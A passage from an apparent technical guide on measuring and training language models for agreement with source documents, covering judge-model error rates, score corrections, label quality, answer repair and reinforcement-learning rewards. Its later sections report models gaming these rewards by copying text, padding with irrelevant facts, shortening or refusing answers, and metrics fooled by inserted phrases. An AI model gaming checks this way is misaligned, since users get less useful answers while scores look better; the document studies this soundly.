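A trade-off is more suitable when the reader will check the answer or when errors do little harm. A researcher who wants an overview of 30 abstracts, with a citation for each claim, may well prefer Q, because opening a citation can reveal a bad claim, but nothing in P points to the six facts it left out. A trade-off also suits first drafts and descriptions like the one of the mural. Even in these cases, the evaluator should publish agreement and coverage separately so that readers with other priorities can apply their own weights.

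For most company chatbots, a mixed rule seems best. An answer fails if the source contradicts it on a point that could cost the customer money or endanger them, or if it leaves out any condition on a short list of essential ones. Other answers get a score for coverage, with a deduction for each minor error. Under this rule, Q fails if it gets the deadline wrong, but it beats P if its three bad claims are about the company's history.

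The claim labels can also make the choice between P and Q unnecessary. Deleting Q's three bad claims would leave 12 supported ones, with an agreement of 1.0 and a coverage of 0.9. The edited answer would beat P under every rule in the first table, but only if the checker identifies the right three claims.

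## How reliable the scores are

Every penalty, gate and deletion described so far relies on a checker's labels. Before launching FACTS Grounding, Jacovi and colleagues measured how often judge models mislabel answers. People marked a set of answers as accurate (fully grounded) or inaccurate, and three judge models graded the same answers.

With a prompt named "span-level", Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 21% of the inaccurate answers and failed 22% of the accurate ones. The paper reports a total of 402 answers, 87% of them accurate, but its error rates almost exactly fit a total of 406, with 344 accurate answers and 62 inaccurate ones. The counts in this table are reconstructed from the second set of figures.

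| | Judge passed | Judge failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | 267 | 77 | 344 |
| Inaccurate answers | 13 | 49 | 62 |
| All answers | 280 | 126 | 406 |

The judge's error rates on accurate and inaccurate answers were nearly equal, but accurate answers were more than five times as common. It therefore flagged 77 accurate answers and 49 inaccurate ones, so only about 39% of its flags were correct. These errors also made the score too low, as the judge passed only 69% of the answers when about 85% were accurate.

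A score can also be nearly right when many of the verdicts behind it are wrong. With a prompt named "implicit span-level", the same judge passed 82% of the answers, close to the 85% that were actually accurate. It failed 39 accurate answers, more than half of all those it failed, but it also passed 28 inaccurate ones, so most of the errors cancelled out in the score.

### Seven prompts and two generations of judges

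Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts with each judge. The first figure in each cell is the share of inaccurate answers that the judge passed, and the second is the share of accurate answers that it failed.

| Prompt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Span-level | 21% / 22% | 79% / 10% | 65% / 10% |
| Implicit span-level | 45% / 11% | 87% / 1% | 87% / 3% |
| Response-level | 73% / 7% | 95% / 4% | 94% / 1% |
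| JSON | 34% / 35% | 56% / 5% | 32% / 17% |
| JSON (alternative) | 47% / 31% | 69% / 4% | 53% / 12% |
| JSON with double-check | 26% / 49% | 37% / 21% | 18% / 39% |
| SimpleQA template | 89% / 1% | 94% / 1% | 98% / 1% |

The response-level prompt asks for one verdict on the whole answer, and judges using it missed most of the inaccurate answers. The JSON prompts ask for a label for each sentence, and judges using them caught more. Adding a double-check caught more still, but Claude then rejected almost half of the accurate answers. The same prompt can also affect judges very differently. The span-level prompt made Claude fairly strict, while Gemini still passed 79% of the inaccurate answers.

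Plain accuracy hides most of this, because a judge that passed every answer would score 84.7%, and only four of the 21 combinations of judge and prompt beat that. Jacovi and colleagues instead chose each judge's prompt by macro-F1, picking the implicit span-level prompt for Claude and the JSON prompt for the other two. With these prompts, the three judges passed 82%, 89% and 75% of the test answers, an average of 82%. A panel can therefore give a score closer to the true pass rate than most of its members do. The chosen prompts probably look slightly better than they are, though, because the researchers selected and evaluated them on the same answers.

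For version 2 of the benchmark, *The FACTS Leaderboard* reports a test on 320 other answers. F1 on inaccurate answers was 46% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 50% for GPT-5, the two judges now in use. The published rates fit 252 accurate and 68 inaccurate answers, which gives these counts:

| Judge | Inaccurate answers caught | False alarms | Flags that were right | Answers passed (79% were accurate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
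| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 of 68 | 42 of 252 | 44% | 77% |
| GPT-5 | 46 of 68 | 69 of 252 | 40% | 64% |

The version 1 judges had F1 scores of 50% to 52% on inaccurate answers in their own test, but only 25% to 34% on the newer answers. The newer test was therefore probably harder, and the higher scores on the older test do not show that the version 1 judges are better than the current ones. Both current judges date from 2025, and later models may do better.

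### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

An evaluator who knows how often a judge errs can work back from the measured score to the true one. Let T be the true share of accurate answers and m the share that the judge passes. Let a be the share of accurate answers that it passes, and b the share of inaccurate answers that it fails. Then

m = aT + (1 − b)(1 − T).

The first term covers the accurate answers that pass, and the second covers the inaccurate ones that slip through. Solving for T gives

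T = (m + b − 1) / (a + b − 1).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The statisticians Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula and adds the condition that a + b must not equal 1. When a + b = 1, the judge passes accurate and inaccurate answers at the same rate, so its verdicts give no information about whether answers are accurate.

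For Claude with the span-level prompt, a is 0.776 and b is 0.790. If Claude passes 60% of a new system's answers, the corrected score is (0.60 + 0.790 − 1)/0.566, or about 69%. Judging also multiplies real differences between systems by 0.566, so two systems 10 points apart would appear 5.7 points apart. The judge's score is too low for systems whose true accuracy is above (1 − b)/(2 − a − b), which is 48% here, and too high for those below it.

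The values of a and b come from a limited number of human labels, and the correction magnifies the uncertainty in them. Apart from some adjustments for small samples, Lee and colleagues' 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √[m(1 − m)/n + (1 − T)² b(1 − b)/k₀ + T² a(1 − a)/k₁] / (a + b − 1),

where n is the number of answers the judge graded, and k₀ and k₁ are the numbers of inaccurate and accurate answers that people labelled.

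The FACTS figures show how large this margin can get. On the 860 public prompts, before evasive answers were disqualified, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 91.4% with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, 82.0% with GPT-4o and 84.9% with Claude. Correcting for the error rates from the judge test gives 91%, 98% and 91%. The corrected scores are somewhat closer together, but each has a margin of error of eight or nine points, up from two to three. Grading more answers would not help much, because the uncertainty comes mainly from the human labels.

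Lee and colleagues show that about 200 labelled examples give an interval just under 10 points wide for a judge with a = 0.9 and b = 0.7 that passes 30% of a very large set of answers. They suggest labelling about ten answers of each kind first, then more of the kind that contributes most to the uncertainty.

The formula can also give impossible results. If Claude passed 80% of a system's answers with the span-level prompt, the corrected score would be above 100%. This can happen by chance or because a and b are wrong for that system.

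#### When error rates differ between systems

A judge's error rates can depend on whose answers it grades. Jacovi and colleagues found that models rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. On a panel of three judges, a bias of about three points in one judge moves a model's average by about one point, which is enough to change the order of Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, whose 2024 scores were spaced 0.6 points apart. The effect varied, however. Before disqualifications, Claude ranked its own answers first on the public prompts and fourth on the private ones.

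Lee and colleagues show that their correction still works when the share of accurate answers differs in a new set, provided that the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is accurate. Fiedler (2026) tested what happens when that condition fails in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, comparing two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with a + b − 1 at 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

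The judge's raw verdicts wrongly put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates made the error worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind with a confidence interval entirely on the wrong side of zero.

An alternative called PPI++ needs human labels for each system. It starts from the share of accurate answers among the labelled ones and adjusts it:

estimate = labelled share + λ × (judge's pass rate on all answers − judge's pass rate on the labelled answers).

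The method chooses λ to reduce the uncertainty. If the judge is nearly useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. In the biology test, PPI++ put Gemma ahead, but its estimated lead of 14.9 points was still far too large.

These were exam questions without a source document, but the problem also applies to source agreement. If one system copies sentences from the source and another paraphrases them, a judge could easily make more mistakes on the paraphrases. Fiedler recommends reporting a, b and a + b − 1 with confidence intervals, and checking whether they differ between the systems being compared. That requires some human labels for every system, which undoes part of the reduction in labelling that made a shared correction attractive.

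### How good the human labels are

All these error rates are calculated as if the human labels were correct. *RAGTruth*, a widely used dataset for training and testing detectors, is an example of careful labelling. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave 2,965 tasks to six models and collected 17,790 answers. The tasks were to answer everyday questions from retrieved passages, describe businesses from structured data, and summarise news.

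Two annotators with degrees in English, communications or a related field independently marked the exact words at fault in each answer. They classed each error as evident conflict, subtle conflict, evident baseless information or subtle baseless information. "Conflict" corresponds roughly to contradicted and "baseless" to unsupported. Answers on which the annotators differed considerably got a third review. The annotators agreed on whether an answer contained an error for 91.8% of answers, but they agreed on only 78.8% of the marked passages.

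Niu and colleagues also added tags for disputed cases. One marks claims that may be true but aren't in the source, such as that a restaurant takes credit cards. Another marks cases where a model read an empty data field as "no". Users of the dataset can decide whether to count these as errors.

The six models' error rates differed widely. Annotators found errors in 14% of GPT-4's answers and 66% of Mistral 7B's. A judge's flags are more often correct when errors are more common, so a judge with the same false-positive and false-negative rates as Claude's span-level prompt would be right in about 36% of its flags on GPT-4's answers and 87% on Mistral's.

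A detector's recall can also differ widely across the four error types. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) reports that its detector found 76% of the text marked as evident baseless information and 83% of the subtle kind, but only 16% of evident conflicts and 18% of subtle ones. Overall recall was still about 66% because conflicts made up only about 17% of the marked text. The detector looks for parts of an answer that match nothing in the source, so it misses most contradicted claims, which usually do have a matching passage. Anyone who plans to penalise contradictions more heavily should therefore measure recall on them separately.

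#### Cases where detectors disagree

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) chose difficult cases for *FaithBench*. They ran five detectors on summaries by ten models and kept passages for which the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. After removing noisy passages, they had 660 summaries of 66 passages. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, labelled errors as unwanted, benign (unsupported but acceptable to a reader) or questionable (open to dispute).

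Even specialists found it hard to judge whether summaries were consistent with their sources. When they worked alone, their agreement was sometimes zero. After discussion, Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.75 for summaries that were either consistent or clearly bad, and 0.58 when questionable cases were a separate category.

No detector did much better than guessing. GPT-4-Turbo had the highest balanced accuracy at 57.7%, followed by GPT-4o at 56.3%, and the best MiniCheck model reached 55.0%. The way the summaries were selected partly explains this, since at least one detector must be wrong whenever five disagree, and all five were among those tested. The figures are not typical of ordinary summaries, but they show that a detector's performance on easy cases is a poor guide to its performance on difficult ones.

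Judges can do much better on this dataset with help. Tamber and colleagues gave judges the annotated examples mentioned earlier and measured a balanced accuracy of 79.5% for GPT-4o and 84.0% for o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. A judge without such examples would probably score lower. A company whose questions mostly concern the same few documents could write examples for those documents, but a general search engine could not do so for every page.

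#### Wrong and ambiguous labels

In *Verify with Caution* (2025), Godbole and Jia tested five metrics on 11 datasets and found that the metrics often gave conflicting results and misestimated how accurate systems were. They acknowledge that their analysis assumes accurate and unambiguous human labels. *Verifying the Verifiers* checked that assumption on 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking datasets.

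Rereading every example would have taken too long, so the researchers had four models check them first. At least one model disagreed with the human label in 40% of cases. The researchers then used three judge prompts to assess the models' reasoning for completeness, coherence and faithfulness, and reviewed the 344 cases that passed all three. They concluded that the human label was wrong in 117 cases, the models were wrong in 68, and the other 159 were ambiguous.

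Of the 1,749 examples, 6.7% had a wrong label and 9.1% were ambiguous. The researchers warn against applying these rates to the full datasets because they had already filtered out many unclear claims and balanced the labels. Contextual ambiguity was the most common kind, for instance when a claim gives a person's full name and the document gives only part of it. Other cases involved vague wording, outside knowledge or rounding.

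Fixing the labels changed the ranking of nine checkers. MiniCheck-7B's macro-F1 rose from 73.4% to 81.2%, but it fell from second place to fifth because larger models gained more. OpenAI's o1, for example, rose from 72.7% to 85.4%. The labels changed most in AggreFact-CNN, a dataset of news summaries on which most checkers do poorly. The number of unsupported examples in that sample fell from 47 to 21, so some of the dataset's apparent difficulty comes from its original labels.

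The method may have favoured the larger models. People reviewed a label only if a language model disputed it, so every correction moved a label towards a model's verdict, and errors that both the annotators and the models made stayed in the dataset. The ranking excluded the four models that had flagged the labels, but similar models could still have benefited. The exact order is therefore uncertain, but a difference of two or three points on an uncorrected dataset is probably too small to choose a checker by.

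Inserting errors artificially gives labels that take little work and seem certain, but it makes detection look too easy. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, trained a detector that reached an F1 of 99.6% on a dataset whose errors a model had produced on request. It reached only 66% to 69% on datasets of errors that models had made naturally.

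### Scores that respond to wording

A metric can match human labels fairly well by relying on superficial features such as shared words. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, trained a simple classifier on such features. They called a summary easy if the classifier was confidently right about it and hard if the classifier was confidently wrong. All six metrics they tested did worse on the hard summaries, with especially sharp drops for the older ones, QuestEval and SummaC.

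They then tried to raise the scores without improving the summaries. They looked for word pairs that were common in high-scoring summaries and picked the phrase "the document discusses". Adding this phrase, or a sentence saying that the summary agreed with the document, raised the scores of SummaC, AlignScore, MiniCheck and another trained metric by 0.10 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Correcting real errors produced comparable gains, except in SummaC's scores, which did not rise. In an extreme case, MiniCheck's score for the claim that water has a "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49 when "The document discusses" was added after it.

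These additions barely changed the scores given by GPT-4o-mini, the prompted judge in the study. It also consistently scored corrected summaries higher than the originals, and paraphrasing had little effect on its scores. Its weakness was a tendency to rely on information from its training instead of the source. When a Wikipedia article was altered to contain a false statement, in 3.1% of cases GPT-4o-mini gave a higher score to a summary that was true but contradicted the article than to one that agreed with it. With unaltered articles, it scored the unsupported summary higher in only 0.2% of cases.

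These results are partly out of date. The metrics that were easiest to fool are specialised models from 2024 or earlier, and a method that extracts claims first should discard empty phrases before scoring. Judges' reliance on prior knowledge seems more persistent: in the study by Ding and colleagues described earlier, newer judges, including GPT-5, accepted most of the sentences that needed a fact from outside the source. A judge is therefore least reliable when a company's policy differs from the usual one, which is also when a customer most needs the answer to follow the document.

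### Long sources, specialist text and other languages

FaithBench mostly uses passages of 100 to 400 words, far shorter than many real documents. Godbole and Jia found that the metrics were biased against heavily paraphrased answers and answers that draw on distant parts of the source. An answer that combines information from the start and end of a long contract may therefore lose points, even when the reader's question requires both.

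Chen and colleagues built a dataset, TRIVIA+, whose sources average 9,300 characters and run as long as 94,000, compared with an average of 1,300 for the question-answering sources in RAGTruth. Their trained detector scored about the same on both, so length alone does not seem to have caused a large drop. But half of the TRIVIA+ sources have fewer than 2,800 characters, so an average score could hide poor performance on the longest ones. Long sources also make human labels less certain, because an annotator has to read the whole source before concluding that a claim is unsupported.

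In specialist fields, a checker's accuracy seems to depend more on the kind of reasoning required than on the vocabulary. On the corrected labels in *Verifying the Verifiers*, MiniCheck-7B had a macro-F1 of 89.8% on SciFact, a set of claims about scientific papers, but only 59.3% on CoverBench, which includes financial tables and other structured data. With nine worked examples in its prompt, o1 reached 93.2% on SciFact and 75.1% on CoverBench. The SciFact sample had only 89 claims, however. MiniCheck-7B did no better than guessing on the scientific claims in the *ThinkCheck* experiment described earlier, so a good score on one scientific dataset is not enough to trust a checker on another.

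The error rates in this section come almost entirely from English text. Ramprasad and Wallace mainly tested metrics designed for English, and they note that the effect of their added phrases on multilingual metrics is unclear. An evaluator working in another language should estimate a and b from labelled answers in that language rather than reuse the English values.

### Which uses tolerate these error rates

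Scores can contain a good deal of error and still be useful for comparing systems over many answers. On the public FACTS Grounding prompts in 2024, before disqualifications, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 69% with one judge and 50% with another, yet all three judges put the same four models at the top and the same three at the bottom. If a judge makes similar mistakes on every system, the scores shift and compress but their order stays the same. However, self-preference, a change of prompt or a few wrong labels could account for a difference of a few points.

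A judge's flags can also help reviewers decide which answers to read first. In the version 2 test, 40% of the answers that GPT-5 flagged were inaccurate, compared with 11% of those it passed.

Judge errors matter much more when the scores are used to block individual answers. At the same error rates, GPT-5 would block 36 of every 100 answers, 22 of them accurate, and let seven inaccurate ones through. Blocking only the answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash also flags would mean fewer accurate answers are blocked. If the two judges' errors were independent, about two thirds of the blocked answers would be inaccurate, but the pair would catch only a third of all inaccurate answers. However, the two judges probably misjudge many of the same answers.

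GPT-5 blocked 69 accurate answers to stop 46 inaccurate ones, so blocking is worthwhile only if delivering a bad answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as withholding a good one. If only 5% of a system's answers contained errors, the same judge would block almost eight good answers for every bad one. That could be justified for answers about doses, but not for answers about opening times. In most cases, it makes more sense to send a flagged answer to a person or a slower check than to block it because of one verdict.

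## Using the scores to correct answers and train models

A program can delete or rewrite the claims that a checker rejects, rather than block the whole answer. Developers can also use a checker's scores to train a model to write better-supported answers. In both cases, the checker's mistakes affect the text that users read.

### Repairing flagged answers

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compares three ways to repair an answer. The study used the 2,700 test answers in RAGTruth, a dataset in which annotators had marked errors word by word. A detector flagged 916 of these answers, and the annotators had found errors in 740 of those. A program split the flagged answers into 7,926 claims, and the model Qwen-2.5-32B estimated the probability that the source supports each one. The 3,014 claims with a probability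 below 50% were sent for repair.

Deletion removes the claim. Replacement swaps it for the most similar piece of source text. Rewriting has a smaller model correct the claim, and falls back on replacement if the correction fails a check. The check rejects numbers, dates and names that aren't in the source, then tests again whether the source supports the edited text. If neither the correction nor the replacement passes, the claim is deleted.

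In one example, the answer gives a woman's arrest date and says she could face 15 years in prison, but the source supports only the prison term. Deletion removes both claims, while replacement and rewriting keep the prison term.

Three judge models then checked all 916 answers for errors. The table shows how many answers each judge marked as faulty and how many claims remained.

| | Unedited | Deletion | Replacement | Rewriting |
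|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty according to Qwen-2.5-32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Faulty according to Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Faulty according to Gemma-2-27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |
| Claims kept | 100% | 62.0% | 71.6% | 79.3% |

All three judges rank the methods in the same order, but their estimates of the effect differ widely. Deletion lowers the rate by 39 points with Qwen as the judge and by 4 with Gemma. Qwen was also used to choose which claims to repair, so its judgements may partly repeat those choices. Gemma labelled almost everything faulty, including 97.7% of the 176 flagged answers that the annotators considered clean. The order of the methods is therefore more reliable than any of the percentages.

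The system also edited 83.5% of those 176 clean answers, and deletion removed an average of 2.7 claims from each edited answer. The detector had left another 1,581 clean answers alone, so the edits affected about 8% of all clean answers in the test set. Some edits may have removed errors that the annotators had missed. But only 40% of the rejected claims that the researchers could match to the annotations overlapped a marked error. By these counts, deletion cut the share of bad claims from 17% to 4% and removed 27% of the good ones.

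At these rates, deletion would not clearly improve answer Q, the example with 12 supported claims and three bad ones from the section on weighing errors. On average, it would remove 2.6 bad claims and 3.3 supported ones. Agreement would rise from 0.80 to about 0.95, but coverage would fall from 0.9 to about 0.7, lowering their average from 0.85 to about 0.83. Deletion would still be worthwhile under a strict gate, which Q fails as written but would pass about 63% of the time after deletion if the checker's errors are independent.

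The number of claims kept is also a poor measure of quality. In one answer, replacement swapped a claim about a restaurant's classy ambience for a source sentence about its overwhelming menu, which counts as keeping the claim. Mulakkayala and colleagues did not measure whether the repaired answers were still useful.

Separate labels for contradicted and unsupported claims would help a system decide whether to rewrite a claim or delete it. If an answer wrongly says that passengers can request a refund after departure, the system can correct it using the rule in the source. If the answer invents a payment time, the source contains no correct time to substitute, so deleting the claim is better. The checker in this study estimated only support, so the system could not distinguish the two cases.

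### Training with a source-checking reward

Repair has to run on every answer, whereas training changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. With a source-checking reward, this works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A checker compares each answer with a source and gives it a reward.
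3. The program compares each reward with the average for that question.
4. It adjusts the model so that answers like the above-average ones become more likely and answers like the others less likely.
5. It repeats this for thousands of questions.

Most of the recent studies below use a version called GRPO, which usually computes each answer's advantage as

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

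If two of eight answers get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the two have an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58. Every word in an answer gets the same advantage, so a bad sentence in a high-scoring answer also becomes more likely. Many developers add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's word probabilities move away from those of the original model. This helps keep the model from losing other abilities as training raises the reward.

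Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, developed this approach for summaries. Earlier researchers had mostly rewarded similarity to a reference summary or used human preferences. Roit and colleagues instead used an entailment classifier to compare each summary directly with its source. Their reward was

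(1 − α) × log(probability of entailment) + α × (closeness to the original model).

With α at 0.1, the share of summaries that human raters considered fully supported rose from 27.3% to 56.6%. Raters also found the new summaries more relevant and more concise. With α at 0.2 and less varied sampling, the share reached only 39.0%, but the summaries stayed closer to their original length.

The classifier accepted 94.7% of the summaries from the model with α at 0.1, a much higher share than the raters accepted. Training cannot remove errors that the classifier doesn't detect. For example, one summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, which was true but not in the article, and the classifier tended to accept such additions.

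The model also learned to leave out details. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose verdict had changed during training, usually from fail to pass, and found that 27 had lost a detail. One summary about an arrest no longer mentioned the suspected offence, manslaughter. By the end of training, the smallest model, with 220 million parameters, was writing summaries half as long as the reference summaries.

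### Binary RAR: one contradiction means no reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, proposed a very simple reward called Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward, or Binary RAR. They took prompts from real chatbot conversations and collected up to ten web pages for each through Google. During training, the model answers without seeing these pages. A keyword search picks the eight most relevant excerpts, and a judge model compares the whole answer with them:

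reward = 0 if the judge finds any contradiction, and 1 otherwise.

The judge does not split the answer into claims, which makes training two to four times faster than with a reward based on VeriScore, the claim-by-claim method described earlier.

According to the paper's abstract, only entirely correct answers score 1. But under the judge's prompt, answers that add details the documents don't mention also score 1. An invented payment time or children's dose therefore isn't penalised if the retrieved pages don't contain one.

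The documents come from a web search and the model never sees them, so Binary RAR trains the model to recall facts accurately or admit that it doesn't know. It does not directly train the model to follow a document that a user supplies.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. Preference training uses a fixed set of answer pairs and teaches the model to prefer the more factual answer in each. AlpacaEval tests general answer quality by having a judge model compare answers.

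| Training | Bad claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Preference training | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

On long answers, Binary RAR has a modest lead over the VeriScore reward, but the difference in general quality is larger. The paper reports that the AlpacaEval score fell by 1.4% in relative terms with Binary RAR and by 22.8% with VeriScore. Across ten tests that also cover reasoning and programming, the average went from 61.6 to 62.2 with Binary RAR and to 59.6 with VeriScore. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, VeriScore lowered the AlpacaEval score by only about 8%, but Binary RAR had a clearer lead on long answers, with 37.7% bad claims against 46.9% for VeriScore.

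Binary RAR made answers shorter mostly by removing errors. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On one set of short questions, the model declined to answer 55%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

The reward doesn't encourage the model to keep those correct claims, since an empty answer would also earn 1. The KL penalty keeps the answers informative. When Chen, Asai and colleagues set this penalty too low in one experiment, the model's answers became short and uninformative.

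### Does the binary reward explain the result?

Chen, Asai and colleagues argue that a binary reward is harder to exploit because it gives no partial credit for changes in style. But their binary reward, Binary RAR, differs from their VeriScore reward in other ways. The VeriScore reward checks claims separately and also counts unsupported ones against the answer. The researchers also stopped VeriScore training after 1,000 steps to limit damage to other abilities, while Binary RAR training typically ran for 2,000.

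They tested three variants to separate some of these differences:

| Variant | Result |
|---|---|
| VeriScore turned into 0 or 1, with a cut-off at 0.5 | General quality still fell |
| Share of claims that the documents do not contradict | The model wrote true but less relevant statements |
| Whole answer rated from 0 to 10 by the same judge | The model adopted styles that the judge favoured |

A binary reward was therefore not enough on its own, and neither was ignoring unsupported claims or judging the answer as a whole, so the combination seems to matter. However, the researchers did not test a reward that splits the answer into claims and gives 1 only if none is contradicted, so the experiments can't show whether splitting itself does any harm. The cut-off at 0.5 is also far more lenient than Binary RAR, since an answer could pass with almost half its claims unsupported.

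*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for binary rewards. It compared a reward of 1 for answers with every claim supported against a reward equal to the share of supported claims. The graded reward did marginally better on individual claims, but there was little difference overall.

The VeriScore comparison also seems to leave out two parts of the method it represents. In that method, from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, an answer with F supported claims out of T earns

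F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × R,

where R is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards precision, the second detail and the third relevance. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. Like Binary RAR, the method trains a model to answer from memory and checks its claims against web pages.

The table shows what each term contributed when the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B. A win rate below 50% means a judge usually preferred the original model's answers.

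| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Adding the detail term to precision lowered the win rate because the model padded its answers with true statements that had little to do with the question, though the change looks like an improvement when judged by precision and the number of supported claims. In an early experiment, a model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by calling him an immigration attorney and then listing facts about immigration law. The relevance term largely corrected this, and the researchers' main model uses it without the detail term. Preference training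 reached nearly the same precision, 67.8%, but its win rate was only 37.8%.

The 22.8% drop in the Binary RAR paper is therefore good evidence against rewarding precision alone, but much weaker evidence against graded rewards in general. The two papers used different starting models and tests, so their best results can't be compared directly.

### Rewards for answers from supplied documents

When a user supplies the document, rewarding only the correct final answer is not enough to keep a model's response faithful to it. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) points out that a model gets most of such a reward by including the expected phrase, and that adding unsupported claims barely lowers it. In *GRACE* (2026), training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on task scores alone improved those scores but lowered a measure of how well its reasoning steps agreed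 with the supplied text from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for supported steps improved both.

Wang and colleagues trained models on questions about 2,000 long web documents. An answer scored 1 if the document supported every claim and 0 otherwise, with small deductions for formatting errors and thin content. On the public FACTS Grounding prompts, the share of fully supported answers rose from 47.1% to 82.4% for Qwen3-4B and from 35.0% to 82.3% for MiMo-7B.

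However, the average number of claims per answer fell from 8.5 to 4.5 for Qwen3-4B and from 14.2 to 6.2 for MiMo-7B. Multiplied by the share of claims that were supported, these averages imply that MiMo-7B's supported claims fell from about 12 per answer to six, so much of what disappeared was correct. Shorter answers also have fewer chances to fail an all-or-nothing test. The same judge model provided the rewards and the final scores, which may make the improvement look larger than it is.

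The deduction for thin content had not prevented this, so the researchers tried two other remedies. Rewarding answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's barely changed the number of claims. Rewarding the number of claims directly increased it, but led to the lowest accuracy of the methods they compared.

Several of the same researchers had more success with checklists in *From Refuse to Richness*. For each question, two language models listed the points that a good answer should contain, and a third merged the lists. The combined reward was

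0.5 × G + 0.5 × coverage,

where G is 1 if every factual sentence has support and 0 otherwise. An earlier section gave this paper's results for open questions, on which Qwen3-4B lost no coverage when the reward counted only support. On FACTS Grounding, where the model has to use a supplied document, it did. The table gives the scores from one of the two judges.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B: fully supported | Qwen3-4B: coverage | DeepSeek 8B: fully supported | DeepSeek 8B: coverage |
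|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.7% | 64.5% | 39.8% | 65.2% |
| Support only | 85.5% | 45.6% | 78.1% | 46.9% |
| Support and coverage | 63.7% | 75.0% | 77.4% | 75.3% |
| Coverage only | 27.1% | 87.8% | 19.3% | 88.3% |

The combined reward kept nearly all of the DeepSeek model's improvement in support and also raised its coverage, but it kept about half of the improvement in support for Qwen3-4B. The equal weights are also risky for some uses, because an answer that covers every point but contains a dangerous error scores 0.5, the same as a fully supported answer that covers nothing.

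*MedAgent-R1* (2026), a system for medical questions, instead uses a gate, rewarding a correct answer only if it also meets a condition on source support. The paper also warns that a model that runs its own searches controls which evidence the checker sees. The model could retrieve very little to avoid having to support its claims, or so much that something is bound to support them.

### Copying, vagueness and refusal

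A model can also raise its reward by copying. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, give a simple formula for this. Let a be the share of a model's own sentences that the source supports, c the share of copied sentences that it supports, and ρ the share of sentences that the model copies. A reward equal to the share of supported sentences is then

reward = a + ρ × (c − a).

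In RAGTruth, annotators found errors in 12.2% of sentences that models wrote themselves and in 1.9% of copied ones. At these rates, copying 80% of sentences instead of 40% raises the reward from 0.92 to 0.96, even though the model's own sentences are no more reliable.

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B with this reward on questions with supplied passages and then tried two common defences. An "empty" sentence here is one that the question alone supports, such as "There is a fee" in reply to "How high is the refund fee?"

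| Training | Reward | Text copied | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected facts included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Source-checking reward | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With a KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

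The reward rose in every case, but the answers contained fewer of the expected facts. Each defence limited copying and led to more refusals and empty sentences instead.

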